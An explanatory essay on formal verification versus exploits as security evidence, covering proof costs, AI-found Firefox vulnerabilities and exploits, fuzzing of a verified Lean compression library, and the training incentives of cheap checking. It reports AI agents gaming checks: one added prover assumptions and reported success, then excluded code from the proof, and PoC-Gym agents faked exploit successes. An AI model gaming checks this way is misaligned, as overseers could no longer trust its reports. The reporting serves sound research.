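Leip explains why proofs take more work for x86 than for RISC-V. Before an ordinary C program runs its own first instruction, the standard library, glibc, sets up memory and picks routines suited to the processor. On x86, this startup tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library used in the RISC-V proofs. One routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 316 instructions with 45 jumps on x86, and 14 instructions with 4 branches on RISC-V.

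The team kept the task manageable by assuming a specific processor model and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. The theorem also allows the program to crash during startup, though it limits what the program can do before it crashes. These are substantial concessions, but proofs about later programs can reuse the processor model and much of the proof machinery, so they should take less work.

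Google DeepMind attempted a more ambitious claim, about secrecy and not just crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in Signal, for the ARM processors found in phones. Their theorems cover forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. They also cover post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after a theft.

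An agent guided by people wrote the specifications, and other agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs. To accept the result, readers have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, or 0.4 percent of what the checker handles. Those 26,000 lines are still three times the length of seL4's C code, and an expert has to read them carefully. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) likewise finds that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

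### How long it takes to check a proof

In principle, checking a proof is mechanical and quick, but a single file of the liblzma proof could take hours and up to 20 gigabytes of memory. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 has 17 million lines. Sutherland recorded that the independent checker nanoda accepted all of it in under 28 minutes, so length doesn't explain the difference in checking time.

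Part of the explanation is that people and agents rarely write out every logical step. They write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression" or "split into cases", and the system runs them to construct the full proof. The kernel then checks that proof. The hours for liblzma include running the tactics, some of which search for a long time before producing anything. The 28 minutes were for checking a proof that another program had already constructed.

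Slow checking also makes proofs take longer to write, because an agent may need to recheck its file after every change. Shlyakhtun and colleagues therefore modified their tools to recheck only what follows a change. They also had agents rework the finished proofs to speed up checking without changing what the proofs established. Most of the reworked files became at least 30 percent faster to check, and the checking time for some single commands fell from 40 seconds or more to less than one.

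A user who receives a finished proof needs to check it only once for all runs of the program, since a successful check covers every input. But the proof applies only as long as the program stays the same. A theorem about an executable refers to particular machine instructions, so even a new compiler version can require regenerating the theorem and repairing the proof. Exploits go out of date too, but an attacker needs to repair an exploit only if the change affects it.

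### Type checking as a cheap proof

Programmers obtain many small universal claims from type checkers, without writing any proofs. A type checker is the part of a compiler that rejects code that breaks certain rules, such as by adding a number to a file name. In Rust, a language designed for memory safety, the rules also govern which parts of a program may use a piece of memory and for how long. The compiler rejects a program that might use memory after releasing it, or that lets two parts change the same data at once. If it accepts the program, neither error can occur on any input, except through code exempted from the rules.

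The argument that these rules are sufficient covers the whole language, so people need to make it only once. After that, checking a program only requires compiling it, which programmers do anyway. Annotations in the code tell the compiler how long a reference remains valid, and they serve the same purpose as Necula's loop invariants. They take up a few characters, whereas the liblzma contracts needed many thousands of lines of proof.

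When the Rust compiler can't determine in advance whether a write will stay inside a buffer, it inserts a test before the write. The faulty length check could still wrap around, but the copy would end in a panic, which stops the program in an orderly way, so an attacker could shut the program down but not take it over.

Android offers the best-known evidence that using Rust reduces memory-safety vulnerabilities. In November 2025, Google reported finding one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Android's Rust code, and it had fixed that one before release. Android's C and C++ code had historically contained about 1,000 per million lines, so the same amount of that code would have had around 5,000. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the Rust code is newer and there has been less time to find its flaws, but thousands would have to be undiscovered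 to close the gap. Memory-safety flaws also fell below 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time.

The guarantee has exceptions because programmers can mark a block of code as unsafe, which lifts some of the restrictions. Rust's standard library needs such blocks to manage memory efficiently, and volunteers and companies have been proving parts of it correct. In the first year they wrote 725 harnesses by hand for one tool and more than 50 proofs for another, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. The guarantee that the compiler checks automatically for ordinary programs therefore depends on laborious proofs about the code underneath.

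Type checking also doesn't enforce most of the rules specific to a program. For example, it won't catch a bug that lets a voter vote twice unless the programmer has expressed the rule against it in the types. Using it on old C code requires a rewrite, so it has spread mainly through new code.

### What it costs to find, build and run exploits

An attacker spends resources on finding a vulnerability, building an exploit that does something useful with it, and running that exploit. On the first step, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser over two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

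Building exploits was much harder for that model. Anthropic had it attack vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. It produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on the same vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, the newer model produced 181 working exploits. In 29 further cases it gained control of the processor's registers, a step towards an exploit. If the two models made about the same number of attempts, the newer one's success rate was about 90 times higher. Mozilla had already fixed all the vulnerabilities in the next version of Firefox.

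Running a finished exploit usually takes seconds, as the five-step check of the 65,532-byte message did. Anthropic focused its search for unknown flaws on memory corruption because crashes and memory-error detectors make these flaws easy to confirm. Claude still had to remove duplicates and rank the remaining crashes by importance, because many inputs that crash a program are of little use to an attacker.

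A crash in a harness needs another kind of check, because the harness may have caused it. FuzzingBrain's *Three Gates Before We File* describes auditing the exact path to each crash. The auditor follows the chain of function calls from the point where the fuzzer's data enters and asks four questions at every level, including whether the harness itself used memory it had already freed.

People still do some of the work. In the disclosure program that Anthropic (2026) summarizes on a public dashboard, outside security firms help to sort the distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produces and to notify the maintainers of the affected software. Checking an exploit by machine takes almost no effort, but a defender who receives hundreds of them has to give each one some attention. An attacker can skip nearly all of this labor and keep the first exploit that works.

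Finding 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox took two weeks, while the proofs for a few thousand lines of liblzma took 70 days. The vulnerabilities were faster to produce, but the results aren't equivalent, because each vulnerability concerns one flaw in a huge program, while the proofs exclude a whole class of flaws from a small one. A fair comparison needs exploits and proofs for the same programs.

### Exploits and proofs for the same programs

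In the annual software verification competition SV-COMP, automatic tools receive thousands of C programs, each with a property it should have, and must decide whether the property holds. They must also supply a witness for each answer, which separate programs called validators check. A tool that reports a bug supplies a violation witness, which guides the validator along a path to the bad state. A tool that reports that the property holds supplies a correctness witness, which contains invariants.

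For years, the competition's rules have given a validator 90 seconds of processor time to check a violation witness and 15 minutes to check a correctness witness, which is as long as the original tool had to solve the problem. These limits reflect how much time the organizers thought each kind of check would need, not how much the checks used on average.

The ten-to-one ratio makes sense given what the witnesses contain. For the original length-checking program, a violation witness would in effect be the number 65,532, and the validator would have to follow only one run. For the repaired program, a correctness witness would contain the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 252, and the validator would still have to carry out the three-part proof itself. The correctness witness is short because it leaves out the routine steps. A Rocq proof includes those steps in some form, so it can be enormous. Proof length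 can thus be traded against checking effort, so either figure alone is misleading.

*Keel* (2026) compares a proved program with an unproved one that does a similar job. Linux lets users run small programs inside its kernel in BPF, originally a format for packet filters like those in Necula's example. Keel checks proofs about such programs and comes with a proof of its own soundness. The team fuzzed it alongside BCF's checker, which has no such proof, by altering valid certificates in about 64 million ways and running both checkers on them with error detectors switched on.

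Fuzzing never made Keel crash, hang, leak memory or set off a detector. In BCF's checker, it found five of the bugs on the team's list, including two that no other method had found, and other failures not on the list. This difference is what one would expect if Keel's proof also holds for the compiled code, which is mainly what the team fuzzed Keel to test. The difference can't be credited entirely to the proof, though, because different people wrote the two programs.

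The proof also made the fuzzing more productive. When BCF's checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, either BCF's checker had a bug or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification, and the team read each case by hand. A proved program can thus serve as a bug oracle for an unproved one, much as the repaired programs did in Anthropic's logic-bug experiment. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing the Lean compression library revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that runs the proved code.

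### What a failed search shows

Searches for exploits and attempts at proofs both fail most of the time, but people can learn different things from the failures. If each run of a fuzzer independently has probability p of reaching a bad state, the chance that N runs all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/N. After the 105 million clean runs on the compression library, a tester could therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one in 35 million random runs would reach a bad state.

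That bound is of little help against an attacker. The 32-bit length check fails for about one length in a billion, so 105 million random lengths would miss the flaw 91 percent of the time. Real fuzzers do better because they favor inputs that reach new parts of the code, but their runs aren't independent, so the bound doesn't apply. The seven planted bugs give a more direct but very rough estimate. If fuzzing finds two bugs in seven, and half of all programs have one bug each, a clean result lowers the chance that a program has a bug from 50 percent to only 42 percent.

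The Firefox experiment shows even more clearly that a search can fail because the searcher is weak. With the code unchanged, the later model produced 181 exploits for vulnerabilities that might have seemed nearly impossible to exploit from Opus 4.6's attempts alone. Even the best models can miss bugs. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that its developers used formal verification to find bugs in the Monad blockchain's software that leading AI models had missed in their trials.

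A stuck proof can be just as ambiguous, because the program may have a bug, the specification may demand something unnecessary, the invariant may be too weak, or the prover may not have found the right argument yet. In the liblzma project, agents had trouble telling these causes apart. When an overly broad command in the proof made a check time out, they sometimes blamed their tools. At other times a sound step timed out because the system had just restarted, and an agent mistook this for a logical error.

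But when a prover gets stuck, the unproved goal describes a situation that the argument has failed to exclude, and somebody can check whether that situation can really occur. With the original length check it could, and the unproved goal led directly to the four exploits. Shlyakhtun and colleagues required any agent that judged a goal unprovable to work out why, propose one exact change to the contract, and explain why the C code satisfies the new version. People then decided whether to accept the change, because an agent that could weaken a contract could make any proof succeed.

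Their proofs exposed a place where the code adds zero to a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing) and subtracts one null pointer from another. The C standard doesn't define either operation on null pointers. An attacker would probably have no use for it, and a fuzzer that waits for crashes would most likely never report it. The prover still had to deal with it, because the proof can't continue past a step with no defined result.

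Larger projects have found many bugs in this way. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. The agents tested each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs and then proved statements about it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions, about 16 percent of CPython, had passed a second agent's review. The work had led to 418 bug reports, about one for every ten functions. About 55 of the bugs can crash the program or corrupt its memory. Most of the others are small, so the count is a better measure of how many odd cases a proof forces people to consider than of how many openings attackers have.

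A search that finds no exploit proves that none exists if the search provably covers every case. Kani, a tool for Rust, does this by translating all runs of a harness, up to a fixed number of passes through each loop, into a logical formula whose solutions are the inputs that cause an error. A solver then either finds such an input or proves that none exists within the loop limit. In *HarnessLLM* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026), a language model wrote 294 such harnesses for nine Rust libraries, taking an average of 145 seconds each, and the harnesses revealed six memory-safety bugs.

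Kani can report a clean result and still miss a bug that needs more loop passes than the limit allows. If the limit is set too high, though, the tool may run out of memory and stop early. The user then has neither an exploit nor a proof, and can't tell from the failure alone whether the code is unsafe or just too large for the tool.

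## What a proof leaves out and an exploit does not

An exploit runs on a real machine, so any odd behavior in the operating system, the libraries or the memory chips affects the result. A proof covers only what somebody has described in logic. In the theorems about the 123 libraries, "Linux" and "the processor" are mathematical definitions, which may differ from the real operating system and hardware.

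A proved claim about a real system is therefore conditional:

(K ∧ A ∧ M ∧ E) → ∀x ¬Bad(P, x)

K means that the checker accepts only valid proofs, and A means that the axioms are true. M means that the machine, including the compiler and any supporting software, behaves as modeled, and E means that everything around the machine also behaves as modeled. Bad(P, x) covers only the bad states named in the specification.

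If an attacker finds an input e that drives the proved program into one of those states on a real machine, then Bad(P, e) is true, so at least one of K, A, M and E must be false. The conditional statement still holds, and so does the theorem about the model, unless the checker was at fault. The exploit alone doesn't identify the false premise, so somebody has to find it. If the attack instead reaches a harmful state that the specification never mentions, it doesn't contradict the proof.

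### Premises that have failed

Each premise has failed in practice, and so have specifications:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs. The team behind *Keel* discovered 13 bugs in BCF's checker, the unproved one that Keel is meant to replace. For some proof steps, the checker read the user's conclusion and accepted it without checking anything. The team forged certificates that would get unsafe programs past the safety check.
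- The axioms are true. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, describes how researchers found a false axiom in the proof of the C compiler CompCert. Because of it, a compiled program could compute an unexpected result.
- Compiled code matches its definition in logic. Trail of Bits based its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on a mismatch in how Lean cuts pieces out of text. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically high position, Lean's definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Together the two results "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction.
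- The processor does only what the model describes. In 2013, researchers proved that the seL4 microkernel keeps information confidential. The Spectre attack later got around this guarantee. Processors guess which way a branch will go and start on the guessed path early, which slightly changes how long later steps take. An attacker can infer secrets from the differences, but the seL4 proof did not cover timing.
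- The environment behaves as assumed. Böhme also describes a study of two designs for protected computing on small devices, both with security proofs. The researchers identified nine assumptions, such as that all components use the same key size, and found a successful attack for every one.
- The specification covers what the owner wants. One of the AI agents in Philipp's study swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys of SSH, a protocol for remote logins. The prover confirmed every condition about the code, and the opening handshake worked. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Nobody had specified the order of the fields.

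### Fuzzing a verified compression library

The Lean version of zlib, a widely used C compression library, is an unusually clear case because somebody attacked it on purpose. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how an AI agent translated zlib into Lean with very little human guidance. The translation passed zlib's existing tests, and the agent then proved that decompressing a compressed array returns the original at every compression level.

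The theorem's 1-gigabyte limit comes from the agent's proof, not from zlib. De Moura, the chief architect of Lean, attributes it to the proof's "fuel", a cap on the number of steps, and says a human engineer would probably have removed it. By June, the theorem in slides from Lean (2026) had a limit that the caller chooses instead.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a Claude agent's search for bugs in the library after all theorems and documentation had been removed, so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be proved. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on compression, decompression and the code that unpacks ZIP and tar archives, with memory-error detectors enabled. It also wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modeled on known zlib vulnerabilities. The 105.8 million runs produced four crashing inputs and exposed two bugs.

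The more serious bug is the same mistake as the one in the faulty length check. To create an array of n bytes, Lean's runtime needs n + 24 bytes of memory, since each array has a 24-byte header. The runtime stored this sum in 64 bits, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it wrapped around to 23. That is too small even for the header, so any data the program then read into the array landed outside it. A 156-byte ZIP file with a stated compressed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes triggered the overflow. Every version of Lean 4 released up to that point had the bug.

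The other bug is in the library's archive parser, which reads the size given in a ZIP file's header and requests that much memory without checking it. A 156-byte file with a header that gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by first comparing the size in the header with the size of the file.

Neither bug contradicts the theorem. Compressing and decompressing an array smaller than 1 gigabyte never requires an array of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, and nobody had proved anything about the archive parser. But the overflow refutes premise M for any Lean program that lets an attacker choose the size of an array. Both attacks go through the parser, so a size check there would have stopped both, though it wouldn't have protected other Lean programs.

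The agent found no memory errors in the C code that Lean generated from the library. This is probably mostly due to Lean's type system, which prevents memory errors in ordinary Lean code whether or not anybody proves theorems about it. The agent didn't know about the proofs when it wrote its assessment, which also credited the type system. The theorem doesn't apply to hostile files, and the experiment didn't test it very hard, since a memory-error detector doesn't detect when a file decompresses to the wrong bytes.

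### Csmith and CompCert

Researchers had seen a similar pattern in compilers 15 years earlier. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their answers. If two answers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so the team could detect a bug without knowing the right answer. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

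This was true even of CompCert, whose optimization stages came with a proof. Its wrong-code bugs were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. Csmith found optimization bugs in all the other compilers, but never found that kind in CompCert. By early 2011, it could no longer find any wrong-code bugs in CompCert's development version. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the team as saying it had devoted about six CPU-years to trying. That failure carries some weight, because Csmith had found wrong-code bugs in every other compiler it tried.

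Fuzzing remained useful for CompCert afterwards. Someone from the CompCert project, replying to the blog post *Trust, But Verify* by Csmith co-creator Regehr, writes that Csmith had found missing cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. The proof allows this, since it covers only programs that CompCert finishes compiling. Csmith also helped validate CompCert's formal definition of the C language, which is one of the proof's premises.

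A proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler mistranslates it. Donaldson (2026) recalls giving talks about a tool that proves programs for graphics processors free of data races, a common timing bug. Audiences often asked whether anyone could trust the graphics compilers. Donaldson started fuzzing them and found bugs in every combination of processor and driver that his team tested.

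### Böhme's argument against guarantees

Böhme argues that we must assume exploitable flaws exist in any sufficiently large software system, including one with a proof. The part of his argument that concerns proofs goes roughly as follows:

1. A proof guarantees that certain properties hold in a certain model under certain assumptions.
2. Nobody can be sure of having listed every property that matters. Google added a tool for cropping images to Android in 2018. Five years later, researchers discovered that the cropped files still contained the parts that users had cut away.
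3. No deduction within a model can confirm that the model matches the real machine. That is an empirical claim, and observations never cover every case.
4. Anyone who checks the assumptions needs compilers, solvers and processors to do it, and has to trust those as well. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that plants a flaw in the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, without leaving any trace in the source code.

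The argument shows that no proof can make the security of a real system certain, but not that every large system has a flaw, because being unable to rule out a flaw is no evidence that one exists. Böhme bases the stronger conclusion on the long record of systems that attackers broke despite credible assurances. For example, one person broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge in a 2024 contest. But none of those browsers has a proof covering the whole program, and Böhme counts seL4 and CompCert among the most secure systems ever built.

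He recommends that developers attack the real system after finishing the proof, work out which assumption or property the attack exposed, repair both the system and the formal description, and prove the result again. They should repeat this until attacks stop succeeding. The fuzzing of the Lean library amounts to the first half of one such round.

### From property to reality

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) distinguishes four levels, with a substantial gap between each and the next: the property that people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. For the length-checking program, the property might be that no stranger can take over the machine, and the specification might be that no write lands outside the buffer. The implementation is the code, and reality is the computer that runs it. A proof can connect the code to the specification,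 and also to the property if somebody has stated it formally, but it can't extend to the computer.

The talk is mainly about proposals to prove that AI systems are safe, given a "world model" that describes their surroundings. Hatfield-Dodds objects that somebody must still show that the model is accurate. One proposal would require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

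How much this objection matters depends on how well people can describe the environment. Nobody can write down how a human body responds to arbitrary DNA. A processor, however, has a published instruction set that its designers tried to follow, and a proof that a program never writes outside a buffer requires few other assumptions about the physical world. The objection is therefore close to decisive against the DNA proposal but much weaker against proofs of memory safety. Hatfield-Dodds still favors verification as one part of a broader portfolio.

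### Why the premises can still be worth relying on

A defender can reply that a proof greatly reduces the number of places where an exploit can exist. In BCF's unproved checker, any of about 5,000 lines of C might contain a memory error. In Keel, such an error requires a mistake in one of a few components outside the proof: the definitions of C and of the kernel's functions, the small program that prints the verified code as C text, and the C compiler, which BCF also needs to be correct. These components still take work to get right, but a reviewer can concentrate on them.

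Many proofs also share premises. All 123 library proofs use one checker and one model of RISC-V, so a test that exposes an error in the model helps all of them. But one false premise can undermine every proof that depends on it. The bug in Lean's runtime put many unrelated programs at risk, though a single patch can fix them all once their developers rebuild them.

People can test most of these premises separately. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a bogus proof that the official kernel accepted as late as version 4.33.0, because a hash collision made it treat different expressions as equal. Checkers that independently worked out the relevant rule rejected the proof. Researchers can also prove properties of the checker itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) verifies parts of a Lean checker in Lean, and the work uncovered a bug that would have let false proofs through.

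Experts disagree about how much such bugs matter. Donaldson has helped to find them in commercial tools that chip designers use to approve designs, but says he is not fully convinced that they pose much danger in practice. An honest author is unlikely to write a false proof that happens to exploit a bug in the checker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a wager on whether, within a year, an incorrect Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. The bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture fell far short of that standard, since anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see the cheat.

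### Specifications that are true but too weak

Sharing premises helps least with specifications, because most of what a program should do is particular to that program. Even the original, faulty length-checking program has a true safety theorem:

∀n (n < 65,532 → ¬Bad(P, n))

Any sound checker would accept a proof of this statement, but its condition on n excludes exactly the four exploits. A reader could easily mistake that condition for a technicality like the 1-gigabyte limit in the Lean library.

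A condition can even exclude every case. Tolmach and Klaus describe researchers who asked an AI system to translate a deliberately wrong algebraic claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The system restricted x to whole numbers of zero or more. No such number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim no longer applied to anything and became provable. In another study they cite, an AI agent wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of them as well-formed, but only 60.5 percent had the intended meaning.

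The model of the program can also be wrong without anyone noticing. When researchers asked for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses. The model passed every check even though it had little to do with Etcd's actual code.

De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". That holds if the agent can't change the statement it has to prove, but an agent that can change the statement can make it easier to prove. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some conditions about its code, it added commands that made the prover assume them, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this in the instructions, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead.

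Philipp also describes a case in which there was no cheating but the specification was too weak. For FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme with several security levels, the prover established only that the code has no run-time errors such as overflows. One routine packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only at the lowest level. The routine was memory-safe but wrong at the higher levels, and only published test values for those levels revealed the mistake.

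Even a proof of full functional correctness can omit a security property. Böhme cites research on compiler optimizations that preserve a program's results but remove protections. Suppose a program overwrites a password in memory after using it. Nothing reads that memory again, so a correct compiler may delete the overwrite as useless. The program's results stay the same, but the password remains in memory for an attacker to find.

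One way to look for gaps in a specification is to damage the program deliberately. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes blind spots in which altered code still satisfies the specification even though the test suite rejects it. For example, if someone alters the length-checking program to reject every message, the proof still succeeds, but a test that sends an ordinary message fails. The owner then knows to add a requirement that the program accept valid messages. This method finds only requirements that the tests already cover. A test that checked only how the cropped picture looked on the screen would not have revealed that the rest of the image was still in the file.

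## Whether cheap checking speeds up attack more than defense

AI models learn many of their skills from practice that a computer scores, so it matters which security tasks a computer can score. Saghir's argument that easy checking favors attackers rests mainly on this point. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI improves fastest at tasks where a machine can score the results.
2. A machine can score an exploit by running it.
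3. No machine can score a defense in the same way.
4. AI will therefore improve faster at attacking than at defending.

Saghir has in mind reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score, called a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An exploit earns 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, moments after the attempt. But when a model that watches a network reports "all clear", nobody can tell at the time whether it has missed a break-in, so nobody knows what reward to give.

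Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from how people use AI rather than how it learns. Attackers want scale, and an attack that fails on one machine may still work on thousands of others, while defenders want reliability, which AI models often lack. This argument could hold even if Saghir's failed, because an easy check lets people use an unreliable model whether or not it helps train a better one.

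### How a cheap check makes up for an unreliable model

Suppose an attempt costs g to generate and c to check, and a fraction p of attempts succeed. Then n attempts cost n(g + c) and yield about np good results, so each good result costs

(g + c) / p

on average. If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a bad result, everything it accepts is good even when the model is wrong 999 times in 1,000. An unreliable model then costs more money but doesn't let any errors through.

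A realistic value of p for exploits comes from *ExploitGym* (2026), a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an AI agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and must write an exploit that runs unauthorized code. Two leading agents succeeded on 157 (17.5 percent) and 120 (13.4 percent) of the tasks. The table uses invented dollar figures to compare an agent that succeeds 17.5 percent of the time with a much cheaper, less reliable one.

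| | Careful agent | Sloppy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $50 | $2 |
| Chance of success | 17.5% | 1% |
| Cost per exploit if a machine checks for 10 cents | $286 | $210 |
| Cost per exploit if an expert checks for $100 | $857 | $10,200 |

The sloppy agent is more cost-effective when an automatic check verifies its output, but it is not worth using when an expert has to do the checking. Cheap checking therefore makes the most difference for the least reliable models.

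The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an agent may be unable to solve some of the 898 tasks however often it tries. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), many older models soon stopped benefiting from larger budgets in cybersecurity tests. Since November 2025, however, AISI has found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

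The same arithmetic applies to proofs. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, had AI agents prove 1,325 theorems about 1,007 short Rust programs written for programming competitions. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them for $1,792. Lean accepted 71 percent of the proofs at the first official check. The average proof took 1.46 submissions, so p was about 0.685. Each submission cost about 93 cents, including its check, which gives $1.35 per proof.

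The team then repeated the run with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper and weaker model, and gave Opus only the theorems Luna failed to prove. Luna proved 1,146 and Opus the other 179. The recorded cost fell by 64 percent to $643, although some sessions left no cost record. The median time per proof rose from about 3 minutes to 32. Using the weaker model didn't make the results less trustworthy, because Lean's kernel checked both models' proofs by the same rules.

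Checking sometimes takes long enough to matter. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, report that Lean processes a typical request in about 0.2 seconds if the mathematical library is already in memory, but that loading the library takes tens of seconds. In the theorem-proving experiments in *RLVP* (2026), the expensive chips that run the model sat almost idle while ordinary processors checked each proof step. Exploit checks can create the same bottleneck because they often have to start a test system in a container.

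### What a model can learn from a score

AI developers use exploits to train models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on an AI model of the same name, describes tasks in which the model receives a project and a known bug and must construct an input that triggers the bug. Google's OSS-Fuzz service supplies tens of thousands of confirmed bugs for these tasks, more than are available for any other kind of security task.

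Even here the developers had to design the check carefully, because a large C program may crash in dozens of ways unrelated to the target bug. An input earns the reward only if the type of error and the function where it occurs match the original bug report. The developers rejected AI judges, which gave different verdicts on the same input. They also decided against testing whether the input still crashes the repaired program, because an incomplete repair would make a correct answer look wrong.

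A score teaches nothing, however, until the model sometimes succeeds. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a common training method that samples eight answers to each task and learns from the differences between them. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from. When each answer succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

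1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is over 99 percent for p = 0.5, about 8 percent for p = 0.01, and less than 1 percent for p = 0.001. So very hard exploits and very hard proofs are equally poor training material for a weak model, even though a machine can check both.

Models can also acquire a skill without practicing it for a reward. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call Mythos Preview's skill at exploit development a step-change over earlier models. According to Tan, that model reportedly received no explicit security training, and its skill at finding vulnerabilities emerged from general improvements in understanding code, reasoning and using tools. If so, practice on ordinary programming tasks helped produce one of the largest known jumps in offensive skill, and understanding code is just as useful for writing patches and proofs. The first premise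 may therefore be true but weaker evidence about attack and defense than it seems.

### Which defensive tasks a machine can score

The third premise is false for proofs. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) notes that "a proof checker cannot be flattered" and cites Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as evidence that a model can keep improving by practicing against a sound checker. Results from 2026 show how far models can get in mathematics when a machine can check every step. Ganguly and colleagues tested a system that runs many copies of one model in parallel, and it proved formal versions of all six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

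Proof tasks have an advantage over exploits as training material. Ganguly and colleagues built a pipeline called AEGIS that generates statements about real programs, some of them deliberately false. A model can earn the reward by proving either the statement or its negation, so it can learn from both true and false claims. A model that looks for an exploit in a safe program never earns a reward, and the lack of reward doesn't show whether the model searched badly or there was nothing to find. So far, the team has used AEGIS to test models, not to train them.

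The missing score is a problem for tasks such as detecting intrusions and judging alerts. Saghir notes that relevant entries in a network's logs may be outnumbered 10,000 to 1. Suppose one event in 10,000 belongs to an attack that nobody discovers. A model that never raises an alarm is right 99.99 percent of the time, but it scores 100 percent on the training logs because the attack isn't labeled in them. A reward based on these logs would teach the model never to raise an alarm. Skilled attackers also delete or forge log entries, so collecting more logs doesn't necessarily help.

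Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, a report from the analyst firm Futurum, goes further than Saghir, claiming that no amount of progress in AI models will give defense the success signal it lacks. Yet Montenegro also expects defenders to shift their spending to controls they can test, for example by checking whether a patch is in place or whether a blocked network path stays blocked. A machine can score all of these tests. The third premise therefore applies well to watching for intruders, which is a large part of defense, but fits the rest poorly.

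### What a wrong result costs each side

Guo and colleagues' point about failure fits into the formula. Suppose the checker isn't sound and accepts a fraction f of the bad results, and that each of these costs its user an amount L. For every good result there are (1 − p)/p bad ones, so the average cost per good result becomes

(g + c) / p + L × f × (1 − p) / p

If p = 0.2 and f = 0.02, there are four bad results for every good one, and the checker wrongly accepts 2 percent of the bad ones, or 0.08 per good one. If an attacker loses $1 on each accepted exploit that doesn't work, this adds 8 cents to the cost of each good exploit. If each accepted patch that is faulty takes down a hospital's computers and costs $100,000, it adds $8,000 to the cost of each good patch.

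When f is zero, the added term is also zero, however large L is. Defenders therefore gain far more from a sound check than attackers, who can manage with unreliable ones. Guo and colleagues are right that attackers can adopt unreliable AI sooner, but their reason applies to the many defensive tasks that still lack a sound check. Where a proof checker is available, the greater harm from failure no longer gives defenders a reason to wait, provided that the specification matches what the owner wants.

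### Faked effects and empty specifications

A model trained with a reward may learn to earn it without doing the task. Researchers have measured this problem, or a similar one, for both exploits and proofs.

In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write exploits for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java software. To pass, an exploit had to finish normally and print a success marker. In most of the runs, it also had to reach a line of the target's code that an AI model had picked out as suspicious. Of 338 runs, 116 passed, but only 65 reached the real flaw, so 44 percent of the apparent successes were false. The false share was 58 percent without the line requirement and 33 percent with it.

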